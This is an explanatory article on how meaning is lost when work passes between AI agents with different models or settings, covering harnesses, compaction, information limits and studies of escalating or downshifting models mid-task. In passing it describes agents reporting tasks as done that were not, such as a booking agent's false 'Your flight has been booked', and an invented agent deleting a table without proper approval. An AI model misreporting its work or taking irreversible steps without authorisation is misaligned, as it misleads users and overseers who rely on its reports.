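# Context loss and misreading at handoffs between AI agents that differ in training or settings

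## What a handoff between AI agents is

A handoff between AI agents is the point at which one agent stops and another takes over all or part of the work, using whatever material reaches it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a codebase, settling a customer's complaint or moving records between databases. Developers may divide such work among agents because a cheaper model can do the routine part, only a specialist agent has access to the billing system, or the first agent has reached the limit on how much text it can process. The agent that passes on the work is the sender, and the agent that takes it over is the receiver.

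The receiver usually gets only part of what the sender knew. It may also interpret that part differently, especially if another developer trained its model or if it runs under different instructions. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats a comparison from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which likens work spread over many sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The comparison makes handoffs between agents look a little easier than they are, because engineers on one project tend to share a trade and an employer, and they can call a colleague from the previous shift if they are confused.

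### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. In *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Kasper (2026) explains that Copilot's model cannot edit a file or run a test by itself.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the context window is the limited number of tokens it can take into account at one time. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that the context window in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, starts with the system prompt and the tool descriptions, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest request. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer writes for the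 agent. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as a web search, a file edit or a database query. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed structure, and other software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window as more text.

That other software is the harness. It gives the model its tools, builds its prompts and runs its actions in a loop until the task ends. Hugging Face warns that engineers have not settled on definitions. Some use "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and output format, while others call everything around the model the harness. The broader meaning suits handoffs better, because a change to any part of what surrounds the model can alter how the receiving agent interprets the work. In this sense, an agent is a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering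 for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

An agent's model and harness can change independently. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a user who picks a Claude model in a GitHub Copilot session still works in the Copilot harness, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*. VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* also distinguishes the agent's role (the instructions, tools and behaviour that apply to a task) and its execution environment (the machine where the tools run). "A different agent" may therefore be a different model, or the same model with a different role or execution environment.

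An agent's record is everything it has written, done and received up to the handoff. Engineers also call it a transcript, trace or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. A record can be wrong about the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked", but the airline's database may have no reservation. An agent that receives the record gets this message even if it is false.

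When a record outgrows the context window, developers use compaction, which replaces the record with a summary so that the work can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool results. It then continues from the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. The model is the same, but it now works much like a receiver, from a summary instead of the full record. A handoff note is a short text of this kind that a sender writes for another agent.

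### Four kinds of handoff

Product documentation often uses "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when control of the conversation moves to a specialist agent. When a manager agent calls a specialist but keeps ownership of the reply, it calls this "agents as tools". Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes much the same distinction. The distinction matters for deciding which agent answers the user, but it matters less for the loss of meaning, because a specialist called as a tool also has to work from what the manager passed to it. Four kinds of handoff have this in common.

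Delegating a subtask is the most familiar kind of handoff. The sender keeps the job and gives a piece of it to another agent, often called a subagent, which starts with its own context window. *RobotUse* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, defines what the sender passes on as a subgoal, the constraints on it and the relevant context. Anything the sender leaves out doesn't reach the subagent, even when the two agents share a workspace. VS Code's *Understand sessions and chats* gives the example of a user who builds a sign-in form in one chat and asks for tests in another. The second chat can read the saved files but not the earlier discussion, so the user must state again that the form should reject an empty email address.

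Reporting back runs in the opposite direction, and it is easy to overlook as a handoff because the work seems to be over. The subagent becomes the sender. *RobotUse* writes the step as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus (g_i, \rho(h^{(i)}))$$

where $H_i$ is the main agent's history before the delegation, $g_i$ the subgoal, $h^{(i)}$ the subagent's own history and $\rho$ the operation that turns this history into a report. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the harness appends the handoff and the report to the main history. The main agent never receives $h^{(i)}$, only $\rho(h^{(i)})$, and the reduction can be steep. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. At 40,000 tokens of work and 2,000 of report, one token comes back for every twenty.

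In the third kind, the receiver takes over unfinished work and the sender drops out. This can be as small as a triage agent passing a customer to a refund agent, or as large as a coding agent leaving half a migration to its successor. Handing over from a weaker model to a stronger one is an escalation, and the reverse is a downshift. Systems differ in what the sender passes on. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that in the company's software kit for building agents, the receiver gets the entire conversation history by default. A developer can filter that history and have the sender attach a few structured fields, such as a reason, a priority or a summary. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a shared workspace for teams of Claude Code agents, where the sender passes on its progress, the files it touched, its decisions, the open questions and the reason the task exists. The paper says the reason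 is the most easily lost of these. The sender also suggests next steps, which the receiver is free to ignore.

Changing the model mid-conversation is the least visible kind of handoff. The conversation continues, but a different model, chosen by the user or by software, writes the next turn. In *Model changes mid-conversation in the Auto Routers*, a post on Cursor's forum, Igor reported that one message went to Anthropic's Opus and the next to xAI's Grok. The reply confirmed that Cursor's router picks a model for each request. The new model then has to continue a foreign history, meaning a conversation or record that a different model wrote. Heule and Katz explain that Cursor switches to prompts and tools that suit the new model, but that the history is still unlike anything in its training and may contain calls to tools it does not have. Cursor therefore adds an instruction telling the model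 that it is taking over from another. The new model can make mistakes even when no text is missing from the history.

Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) compares three ways to share context among agents that separate teams run as separate services: all agents read from one shared store, the coordinating agent includes the context in each message, or each agent keeps its own store. Microsoft's engineers chose the second, with a summary of the conversation after every ten turns, and accepted that each summary could lose details or introduce inaccuracies.

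### Different foundations and different settings

Two models can differ in their training data, their tokenizer and their later training, which textbooks such as Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treat as separate parts of how developers make a model. From the text in its training data, a model learns what words usually mean and how tasks usually go. The tokenizer splits text into tokens using its own vocabulary, so the same note can take more tokens for one model than for another. After this general training, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and on judgements of which answers people prefer. Heule and Katz, engineers who adapt a product to both OpenAI's models and Claude, find OpenAI's models more literal in following instructions and Claude more tolerant of imprecise ones. This is their impression, and they give no measurements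 for it.

Models also differ in conversation format. Each developer trains its models with particular markers that separate the system prompt, the user's turns and tool results, and often with particular tools. For example, Heule and Katz report that OpenAI's models learned to edit files through patches, which list the lines to change, while Anthropic's learned to replace one string of text with another. Either model can use either method, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and produces more mistakes. Models also differ in reasoning style, which is how they work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers differ in how much of that text they release. *AgentBaton* (2026) notes that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 expose their full chain of thought and GPT-5.6 Sol does not, so even a complete copy of the available record can lack the sender's reasons. Models from one developer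 that share much of their training data and methods form a model family, and differences within a family tend to be smaller.

When people speak of agents with "different parameters", they commonly mean different settings, although in machine learning the parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The settings are everything about an agent that someone chooses after training: system prompt, tools, permissions, context limit, sampling and reasoning effort. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking a person. Sampling is how the software picks each next token from the likely candidates, and it can make the output more or less varied. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through before it answers.

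Two copies of one model can differ greatly because of their settings alone. Anthropic's documentation on Claude Code subagents lists model, tools, permission mode and effort among the fields a developer can set for each subagent. A custom subagent receives its own system prompt and a few details about its environment, but not the main agent's system prompt. The two built-in subagents for exploring and planning also start without the project's CLAUDE.md files, where teams commonly write down their rules. The main agent has to follow a rule in those files, but the exploring subagent won't know about it unless the main agent repeats it.

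### Three ways to lose meaning

An invented example shows how little has to go wrong. Agent A has prepared a database migration for a client's billing department and has copied the first table. It now hands the work to Agent B, which runs on another developer's model and has different tools. A's harness asked a person before every deletion; B can delete tables on its own. A knows four things that bear on the rest of the job:

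1. Nobody may drop the old invoices table until the finance department signs off.
2. The copied invoices are probably complete, but A compared row counts for only a sample of months.
3. A first tried to copy the table in a single pass. The database cut the connection, and A went over to small batches.
4. In this client's tickets "priority 1" means least urgent, and 5 means most urgent.

A writes a handoff note of 40 words:

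> The invoices have been copied to the new table, and the row count has been confirmed complete. The remaining steps are to copy the payments table, switch the app over, drop the old invoices table after sign-off, and then fix open tickets 207 (priority 5) and 212 (priority 1).

A busy colleague might well have written it. Ticket 207 concerns customers who receive duplicate bills, and ticket 212 a misspelt column heading.

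| What A knew | What reached B | What B does | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping the old table until finance signs off | "after sign-off" | Finds the engineering lead's approval of the migration script, takes it for the sign-off and drops the table | Rewording |
| Count probably complete, from a sample | "row count confirmed complete" | Skips a full count and switches the app to a table that may lack rows | Rewording |
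| Copying in one pass failed | Nothing | Copies the payments table in one pass and loses the connection again | Omission |
| "Priority 1" means least urgent | "priority 1", unexplained | Corrects the heading first while the duplicate bills go on | Misreading |

In an omission, the sender leaves information out. In a rewording, the sender changes the information while writing it down, as when a probable result from a sample became a confirmed one. In a misreading, the receiver gets the words as they stood in the record but takes them to mean something else. Omission and rewording are not always easy to tell apart, because one could say that A merely omitted the word "finance". It is useful to count a change as rewording if the note still makes a statement on the subject, since that statement can affect whether the receiver checks further. An agent that finds nothing about earlier attempts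 may look in the logs, whereas one that reads "confirmed complete" has a reason not to count again.

A person who compares the note with A's record can find the omission and both rewordings. The misreading is harder to find because the ticket numbers and priorities match exactly, and the error appears only in the order in which B works. B's mistakes are understandable, since many ticket systems use priority 1 for the most urgent work, and an approval from the engineering lead is a kind of sign-off. A second copy of A, starting from the same 40 words, could make all four mistakes. The differences between A and B affect how likely the mistakes are and how much damage they do. A model with different training may interpret "sign-off" more or less strictly, and A's permissions would have given a person the chance to stop the deletion.

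Handoff loss is how much worse the work goes after a handoff than it would have gone if the sender had continued with its full record. A flawless migration is the wrong standard for comparison, because A might also have forgotten the finance department. If A would have dropped the table too, that mistake does not count towards the loss.

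## How a handoff loses or changes meaning

A receiver learns about the sender's work through a message, and the message limits what it can learn. Let $S$ be the sender's state, meaning everything in its context that bears on the job. The sender writes a note $N$ based on $S$, and the receiver forms its own picture $R$ from the note. If the note is the receiver's only source on $S$, then

$$I(S;R) \le I(S;N)$$

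where $I$, the mutual information, measures in bits how far one thing narrows down another. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The receiver cannot have more information about the sender's state than the note carries, no matter how capable its model is or how long it reasons.

In the migration example, suppose Agent A was equally likely to have done any of four things with the copied invoices: no check, a count for a sample of months, a full count, or a full count plus a comparison of totals. Identifying which one it did takes two bits. A note that shows only whether Agent A did a full count carries one bit, so Agent B still has to guess between two cases.

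The inequality limits only what B can know about A's state, so B may still know far more about databases than A does. The limit also stops applying once B has another source on A's work, such as A's log or the database itself. Bits measure the amount of information regardless of its importance, so a note can carry thousands of bits about column types and still leave out which department has to approve a deletion.

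### When two situations produce the same note

A would write "priority 1" in its note whether 1 meant most urgent or least urgent, so B can't work out which meaning is right by thinking harder about the note. B still has to start with one of the two tickets, and either choice would be wrong under one of the meanings.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, turns this observation into an exact condition. Let $x$ be a possible situation, $\Omega(x)$ what the agent observes in that situation, and $C(x)$ the set of actions that are valid there. A rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation $y$,

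$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

In words, all the situations that look alike must share at least one valid action. An agent that sees only $y$ takes the same action in all of them, so that action must be valid in each. Conversely, if they share a valid action, the agent can take it. Heng credits the underlying idea to older work on reinforcement learning and distributed computing, and claims the condition on valid actions and its consequences for teams of agents as new.

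A note can merge two situations harmlessly, because the condition is about actions. "After sign-off" leaves open whether finance or engineering must approve, but B could still have waited for both, which is valid in either case. With the tickets, B had no cautious option that was valid in both cases, unless it could ask someone.

If $k$ situations look alike to the receiver and no action is valid in more than one of them, no strategy, including random guessing, can guarantee a success rate above $1/k$. A hint of $b$ bits raises that ceiling to $1/\lceil k/2^b\rceil$. With eight such situations, one bit raises it from 1/8 to 1/4, and three bits raise it to 1. Adding agents that only exchange messages with one another doesn't raise the ceiling, because everything they write derives from what they had already observed. A reviewer who reads the same note as the receiver may catch a reasoning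 error but cannot supply the missing fact. A tool can supply it if the tool's result distinguishes the situations.

Heng tested this with logs of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and reapply changes to a shared setting. The model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the version now in force. In half the trials the last event was blacked out, leaving three possible answers and a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

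| What the model had | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five attempts | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that could not read the hidden event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could read it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
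| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the low scores is significantly better than chance, as expected, because Heng built the tasks so that nothing in view revealed the hidden event. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't estimate how often real handoff notes merge situations that need different actions.

Without the fact, the confidence that gpt-6-sol reported fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which is about right for a one-in-three guess. A companion study gave 80 new tasks to two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when a sentence named the current version. Without that sentence, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku solved 0 to 6, while random guessing would have solved about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that had been in force before the hidden event, and always assuming that nothing has changed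 can do worse than guessing at random.

In another of the ten studies in Heng's paper, a fact changed after an agent in a simulated telecom help desk had read it but before the agent acted on it. With ordinary policy checks in place, the agent acted on the old information in 10 of 10 episodes without checking it again. This happened in 0 of 10 episodes when the harness recorded what the agent had read and rechecked it before each change the agent made. The researcher injected the changes to the facts, so the results don't measure how common such changes are, but they show that a note can be accurate when the sender writes it and wrong by the time the receiver uses it.

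Handoffs can each look correct while the combined result is impossible. Heng gives the example of a beam whose length one agent records in metres, a second in millimetres and a third in inches. If the conversion from millimetres to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4, a length of 1 m becomes 1.016 m when it is converted back to metres, though each conversion looks plausible by itself. In the experiment, agents matched concepts across several vocabularies. One agent that saw all the material left no hidden conflicts in 40 tasks. When separate agent calls each handled one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a conflict, and checking each pair found none of them. Under an older theorem from database research, pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, as in a straight line from planner to coder to tester, but may not be enough when the overlaps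 form a loop.

Another study examined which facts a receiver needs. Finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally hard in general. It is easier to find a set that is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest, by starting with a few fields, searching for two situations that look identical in those fields but that the rules treat differently, and adding a field that distinguishes them. In simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times, this procedure incurred 28% of the cost of passing on every field. The simulation used no language model, and it could list every possible situation in advance. A coding agent halfway through a migration has no such list, so the procedure is more useful as a way to look for gaps in a note than as an algorithm to run on it.

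Heng is the sole author, works at a company called Tote AI, and had not yet released the code. Readers can check the theorem's proof themselves, but they have to trust Heng's report of the experiments, and the agent experiments are small.

### How a reader's expectations fill the gaps

Haiku's answers followed a pattern because a model that lacks a fact tends to assume the usual case. In a simple Bayesian account, a reader starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible reading before seeing the note, and then updates it using the note. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) suggests thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. This interpretation suits language models because it doesn't require deciding whether they have beliefs.

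In iterated learning, each generation learns a language from the one before, and the language changes as it is passed on. The first learner sees some data, settles on a hypothesis and produces new data from it. The second learner sees only that new data, and so on down the line. Suppose all the learners have the same prior, and each picks a hypothesis with the probability it assigns to that hypothesis after seeing the data. A mathematical proof shows that, after enough links, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis is just its prior probability, as if nobody had received any data.

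A chain of handoff notes can serve as an example. Suppose that under rule A, priority 1 is the most urgent, and under rule B, priority 5 is. Rule B is true for this client, but it is unusual, and each reader gives it a prior of 20%. Each note states the writer's rule correctly 90% of the time. A reader whose note states rule B gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx 0.69$$

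and a reader whose note wrongly states rule A gives rule B about 0.03. The first reader therefore adopts rule B with probability $0.9\times0.69+0.1\times0.03$, or 63%. The second reader learns from whatever the first one adopted, and the chance falls to 43%. After three links it is 32%. In general, after $n$ links it is

$$P_n \approx 0.2+0.8\times0.532^{\,n}$$

which tends to 20%, the prior. No reader in this chain reasons badly. The fact about this client enters only once, at the start, while the expectation that 1 means most urgent acts on every reader.

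The table uses the same formulas to show how much the chance that a reader still holds rule B depends on the accuracy of the notes and on how the reader chooses.

| Reader and notes | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples its reading; notes 90% accurate | 63% | 43% | 32% | 20% |
| Samples its reading; notes 99% accurate | 95% | 91% | 86% | 20% |
| Always takes the likeliest reading; notes 90% accurate | 90% | 82% | 76% | 50% |
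| Always takes the likeliest reading; notes 75% accurate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better notes slow the drift but don't change where it ends. In a pipeline with two or three handoffs, the speed matters much more than the end point. A reader that always chooses the most likely interpretation follows the note as long as the note is accurate enough to outweigh the prior. Below 80% accuracy, the threshold here, the reader ignores the note and rule B is lost at the first handoff.

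The result for sampling readers depends on strong assumptions. All the readers must share one prior and one way of writing notes. Each must see only its predecessor's note and know how often notes are wrong. The chain must also be able to move from any hypothesis to any other, so that it cannot get stuck.

Language models may break all of these assumptions. Agents from different developers may not share a prior, and Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Extremists Win* that a shared prior is often an unreasonable assumption even for people. In an earlier version of the paper, simulations of mixed groups showed that the learners with the most extreme biases systematically distorted the chain. If that carries over to agents, a single model with a strong default about priority numbers could affect a pipeline out of proportion to its share of the links. Breaking the assumptions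 can also help, as when an agent opens the client's ticket guide and brings the fact back into the chain.

Models do not always sample their answers in the required sense, either. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), applied the method to language models and warned that ignoring the differences between neural networks and Bayesian learners could make a chain degenerate. Cui and Yu, in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), repeated one of the tasks from that work. A model sees how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and predicts the number in 100. Software then draws ten new tosses at the predicted rate and shows them to the model. GPT-4o mini mostly scaled up the count, predicting about 70 heads in 100 after seeing seven in ten. A chain of such answers eventually reaches ten heads or none and stays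 there. Treating that end point as a measure of the model's expectations would lead to the conclusion that it expects coins always to land on the same side. Three of the other five models did behave like samplers on this task, and all six did when the question was about life expectancy. These results cover only two tasks and models from 2024.

The worked example's qualitative prediction therefore carries over to AI agents more easily than its exact percentages, which should not be taken as forecasts. It predicts that notes put unusual facts at greater risk than usual ones, and that the risk grows with each link in the chain. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites the drift prediction and measures what chains of language models retain about tasks with known rules.

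### Is text the wrong medium?

Some researchers locate the problem in language itself. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, start from the fact that a model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, and turns them into words only at the end. They describe writing a message as a function $f$ from the model's internal states to text. Many internal states can produce the same text, so the receiver cannot run $f$ backwards and recover the state that the sender was in. They then add up the squared distance between the sender's states and the receiver's reconstructions,

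$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the sender's state at step $t$ and $\hat h_t$ is the reconstruction. They argue that this loss cannot reach zero with ordinary text and that it builds up over a conversation. They also argue that training a model to predict the next token does not prepare it to keep a stable role or track what other agents are doing. Their proposal is to design models that exchange structured internal states directly.

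The first step is sound. A short message does merge many internal states, which is also what makes a summary useful. But the argument omits Heng's condition, that merging two states does harm only if they call for different actions. Two internal states of Agent A may differ in thousands of numbers and both lead B to copy the payments table in small batches. $L$ would count that difference as a loss, though the migration would go just as well. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment that connects $L$ with failed tasks.

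It is also doubtful that text itself causes the loss. An ordinary language model computes its internal state from the tokens in its context, so a second copy given the same tokens would arrive at the same state apart from small numerical differences. Loss begins when the sender shortens the record, when part of its reasoning stays hidden, or when a different model takes over. In the last case, even the distance in the formula is hard to define, because the two models' vectors may differ in length and the same position may mean different things in each.

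Some of the failures that Zhou and colleagues cite would still occur if agents shared their internal states instead of text. For example, some agents report a task as complete without having carried it out. If the sender's internal state also represents the task as complete, copying that state would pass on the same error, and a person would find it harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, since they value text as a way for people to read and debug what agents do.

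Heng's hidden-event tasks are slight evidence in favour of text, because one plain sentence raised the score from chance to 40 of 40. But the deciding fact in those tasks fits easily into a sentence. A sender that has spent hours in a codebase may have learned something harder to put into words, such as a sense of which modules tend to break together. The case for channels other than text is strongest for such knowledge, but supporting it requires tasks where a careful written note fails and a direct transfer succeeds.

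### Missing or misread

The data-processing inequality limits how much information can reach the receiver, but it does not guarantee that the receiver will interpret that information correctly. Suppose the sender always writes the day before the month and the receiver always reads the month first. For dates up to the twelfth, the receiver reads 3 April as 4 March and 4 March as 3 April. Measured in bits, no information is lost, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it, but the receiver still does the work on the wrong day.

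A handoff can fail because information is missing, or because the receiver misreads or fails to act on information it has. A fuller note or a lookup tool can supply missing information, but a stronger model or a second reviewer won't help unless it brings in a new source. Heng treats the second kind of failure as a fault in how the agents work together, which means that better reading, clearer wording or an outside check could fix it. Different models may well misread different things.

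"Priority 1" in the migration note shows that lost context and misreading can be hard to tell apart. The words arrived intact, so B misread them. But the note never said which end of the scale was urgent, and a receiver that had worked for many clients could not have worked it out. One more sentence in the note would probably have been enough. If B had received that sentence and still started with the misspelt heading, further explanation would probably not have helped.

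This suggests a practical test, which is to state the fact plainly in the receiver's context and run the step again. Doing so fully solved the hidden-event tasks. It helped much less in another of Heng's experiments, where a team of agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs. When every agent could see the current count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. Teams stayed within it when the harness enforced it, for example by refusing the twenty-first command or by giving each role a fixed share of the 20.

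## Deciding when to hand over, to which model, and with how much history

When an agent is doing badly halfway through a job, its developer can let it continue, restart the job, or hand the work to another model. The developer may also want to change models when the agent is doing well, if the hard part is over and a cheaper model could finish. If the model changes, someone also has to decide how much of the record to pass on. Experiments from the second half of 2026 measured the effects of these choices, mostly for coding agents.

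### Continuing or starting again

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether restarting with the same model helps when a run begins poorly, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on real software issues. It tested whether the first 20,000 tokens of a run can be used to predict that it will fail. By that point, 88% of the runs in the main collection had executed tests and a third had edited code.

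Many issues had several runs, so the researchers could test whether a predictor scored a successful run higher than a failed run on the same issue. Every predictor they built, including a small language model trained for the purpose, was right half the time, no better than guessing. The predictors did somewhat better across different issues, because some issues are harder than others. Early trouble is therefore some evidence that an issue is hard, but it is almost no help in predicting which attempt at that issue will fail. A second attempt by the same model faces the same issue.

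They then replayed the recorded runs under fixed token budgets. In 216 of 224 configurations, abandoning low-scoring runs at 20,000 tokens and starting over solved fewer issues, at a higher average cost, than continuing them. With a 75,000-token limit, for example, one agent solved 46.2% of its issues without restarts and 41.5% with them.

A restart works better when the new run can use work from the old one. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a monitor expected to fail and restarted the same model with a fresh budget and no history. The new run could inspect the old run's code edits and apply or ignore them. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while a restart with nothing carried over reached 66.8%. The gain required a monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

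Some jobs cannot be restarted. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, describe an agent that has paid an invoice the user confirmed but still has to send the receipt. A successor that starts over may pay twice, and one that reports success leaves the receipt unsent. The successor has to send the receipt without repeating the payment. A coding agent with its own copy of a repository can usually discard its edits, so coding tasks are convenient for comparing restarts with handoffs.

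### The price of changing models midway

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, measured what happens when one model takes over another's unfinished coding task. It used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real issues from open-source projects, with tests to check whether a fix works. The two model pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, each combine a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one from the same developer. The study's 58,000 runs covered handoffs in both directions, at seven switch points, and with each form of history tested.

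The switch points run from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps that the first model needs for tasks of similar difficulty. At the 25th percentile, a medium task passes from Haiku to Opus after 51 steps, but from Opus to Haiku after only 16. The receiver always finds the files as the sender left them. The history comes in four forms:

- The full record, word for word, with no notice that the model has changed.
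- A summary by the sender.
- A summary by the receiver, which reads the full record once and then continues from its own summary.
- Files only, with the original task and a line saying that a previous agent worked on it and that its changes are still there.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the cost of abandoning the weak model's attempt and restarting with the strong model on the original files. They added the weak model's cost up to the switch point to the cost of a complete run by the strong model, and used the strong model's own pass rate as the pass rate for the restart.

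Two scores place each handoff between the weak model and the strong one. If $R_m$ is the pass rate of strategy $m$ and $C_m$ its average cost per task, quality recovery $Q_m$ and savings retention $S_m$ are

$$Q_m=100\,\frac{R_m-R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}}}\qquad S_m=100\,\frac{C_{\text{strong}}-C_m}{C_{\text{strong}}-C_{\text{weak}}}$$

Quality recovery is 0 if the handoff does as well as the weak model alone and 100 if it matches the strong one. Savings retention is 100 if the handoff costs the same as using the weak model alone, 0 if it costs the same as using the strong model alone, and negative if it costs more than that.

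Escalating from Haiku to Opus with the full record solved 69.2% of the tasks, against 60.7% for Haiku alone and 79.2% for Opus alone, so quality recovery is 8.5/18.5, or 46%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they average the ratios calculated at each switch point. The handoff cost \$1.61 per task, against \$0.40 for Haiku and \$0.72 for Opus, so savings retention is −0.89/0.32, or about −280%. Abandoning Haiku's attempt and restarting with Opus would have cost \$0.90 and solved 79.2%. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would have cost \$1.12.

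The table gives the pass rate and the average cost per task in US dollars. The single-model figures differ between directions because each comparison includes only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

| History passed on | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: weak model alone | 60.7%, 0.40 | 58.7%, 0.06 | 54.6%, 0.41 | 63.6%, 0.05 |
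| None: strong model alone | 79.2%, 0.72 | 83.7%, 0.47 | 75.8%, 0.85 | 85.8%, 0.47 |
| None: abandon, restart with strong model | 79.2%, 0.90 | 83.7%, 0.51 | – | – |
| Full record | 69.2%, 1.61 | 67.5%, 0.36 | 65.6%, 0.51 | 81.0%, 0.41 |
| Summary by the sender | 71.8%, 0.75 | 68.8%, 0.27 | 66.8%, 0.52 | 79.8%, 0.43 |
| Summary by the receiver | 69.6%, 0.98 | 68.8%, 0.43 | 63.7%, 0.53 | 80.4%, 0.42 |
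| Files only | 72.4%, 0.81 | 79.7%, 0.50 | 60.9%, 0.59 | 75.4%, 0.43 |

The best form of history to pass on depends on the direction of the handoff. In escalation, when Sol takes over from Luna, removing Luna's record and leaving only the files raises quality recovery from 36% to 84%. In downshift, when Luna takes over from Sol, removing Sol's record lowers it from 79% to 53%. The Claude pair shows the same pattern with smaller changes, from 47% to 64% in escalation and from 50% to 28% in downshift. In all four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rate between the full record and files only excludes zero. Passing on a summary instead of the full record has a less consistent effect.

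Missing information cannot explain the escalation result, since the full record contains everything that the files-only handoff leaves out. An ideal reader would never do worse with more to read, so Sol, which did worse with the full record, must have used the extra material badly. Ganz and colleagues suspect that a strong model becomes anchored to a weaker model's mistakes. This fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

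When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record in its context, each step cost 2.2 times as much as with Haiku's summary, while the number of steps was similar. When Haiku took over from Opus without Opus's record, it took 1.6 times as many steps as with a summary by Opus, presumably because it had to work out again what Opus already knew. The Claude pair also leaves little room for savings, because Haiku needs about 80 steps where Opus needs 31 and so costs more than half as much per task. Luna, by comparison, costs about an eighth as much as Sol.

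Even the best escalation looks worse than a restart. Passing Luna's files to Sol solves 79.7% of tasks for \$0.50, while discarding them and starting Sol afresh solves 83.7% for \$0.51. The two options differ only in Luna's leftover edits and the line that mentions them, so the edits themselves may hinder Sol. The case for the files-only handoff with Claude is weaker still. It costs \$0.81 in the main results but \$0.94 in a follow-up on nearly the same tasks, where the other costs barely change. At the higher cost, it is more expensive than a restart and solves fewer tasks.

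That follow-up tested whether it helps to tell the receiver that a different model did the earlier work, much as Cursor does when a user switches models. Opus's pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5% and the cost rose by five cents, so the comparison hardly changed.

Timing also affects how much of the quality gap a handoff recovers. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of the gap when it took over early, between the 5th and 15th percentiles, and 39% when it took over later. When Haiku took over from Opus, recovery rose from 35% to 61% as Opus did more of the work before the handoff. On the hardest tasks, escalation with Haiku's summary recovered 74% of the gap and kept 42% of the savings, but that result rests on about 24 tasks per switch point. On easy tasks, every form of Claude escalation cost far more than Opus alone.

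Each configuration ran once per task, so the study does not show how much results vary between runs. The dollar figures also depend on providers' prices, including discounts for text a model has recently processed.

### When the facts arrive late

In SWE-bench, the agent has the whole assignment from the start. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks from Lost in Conversation, a benchmark in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time and only the last answer counts. All these handoffs passed on the full record. With Claude, escalation recovered 86% of the quality gap and kept 36% of the savings, while downshift recovered 31% of the gap and kept 53% of the savings.

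The order of the two directions reverses here because neither model can solve the task until the last requirement arrives, so the receiver is the first model that can. In tasks that required calling software functions, Opus took over only for the final message and matched its standalone score of 70.5%, while the pair kept 77% of the savings from using Haiku.

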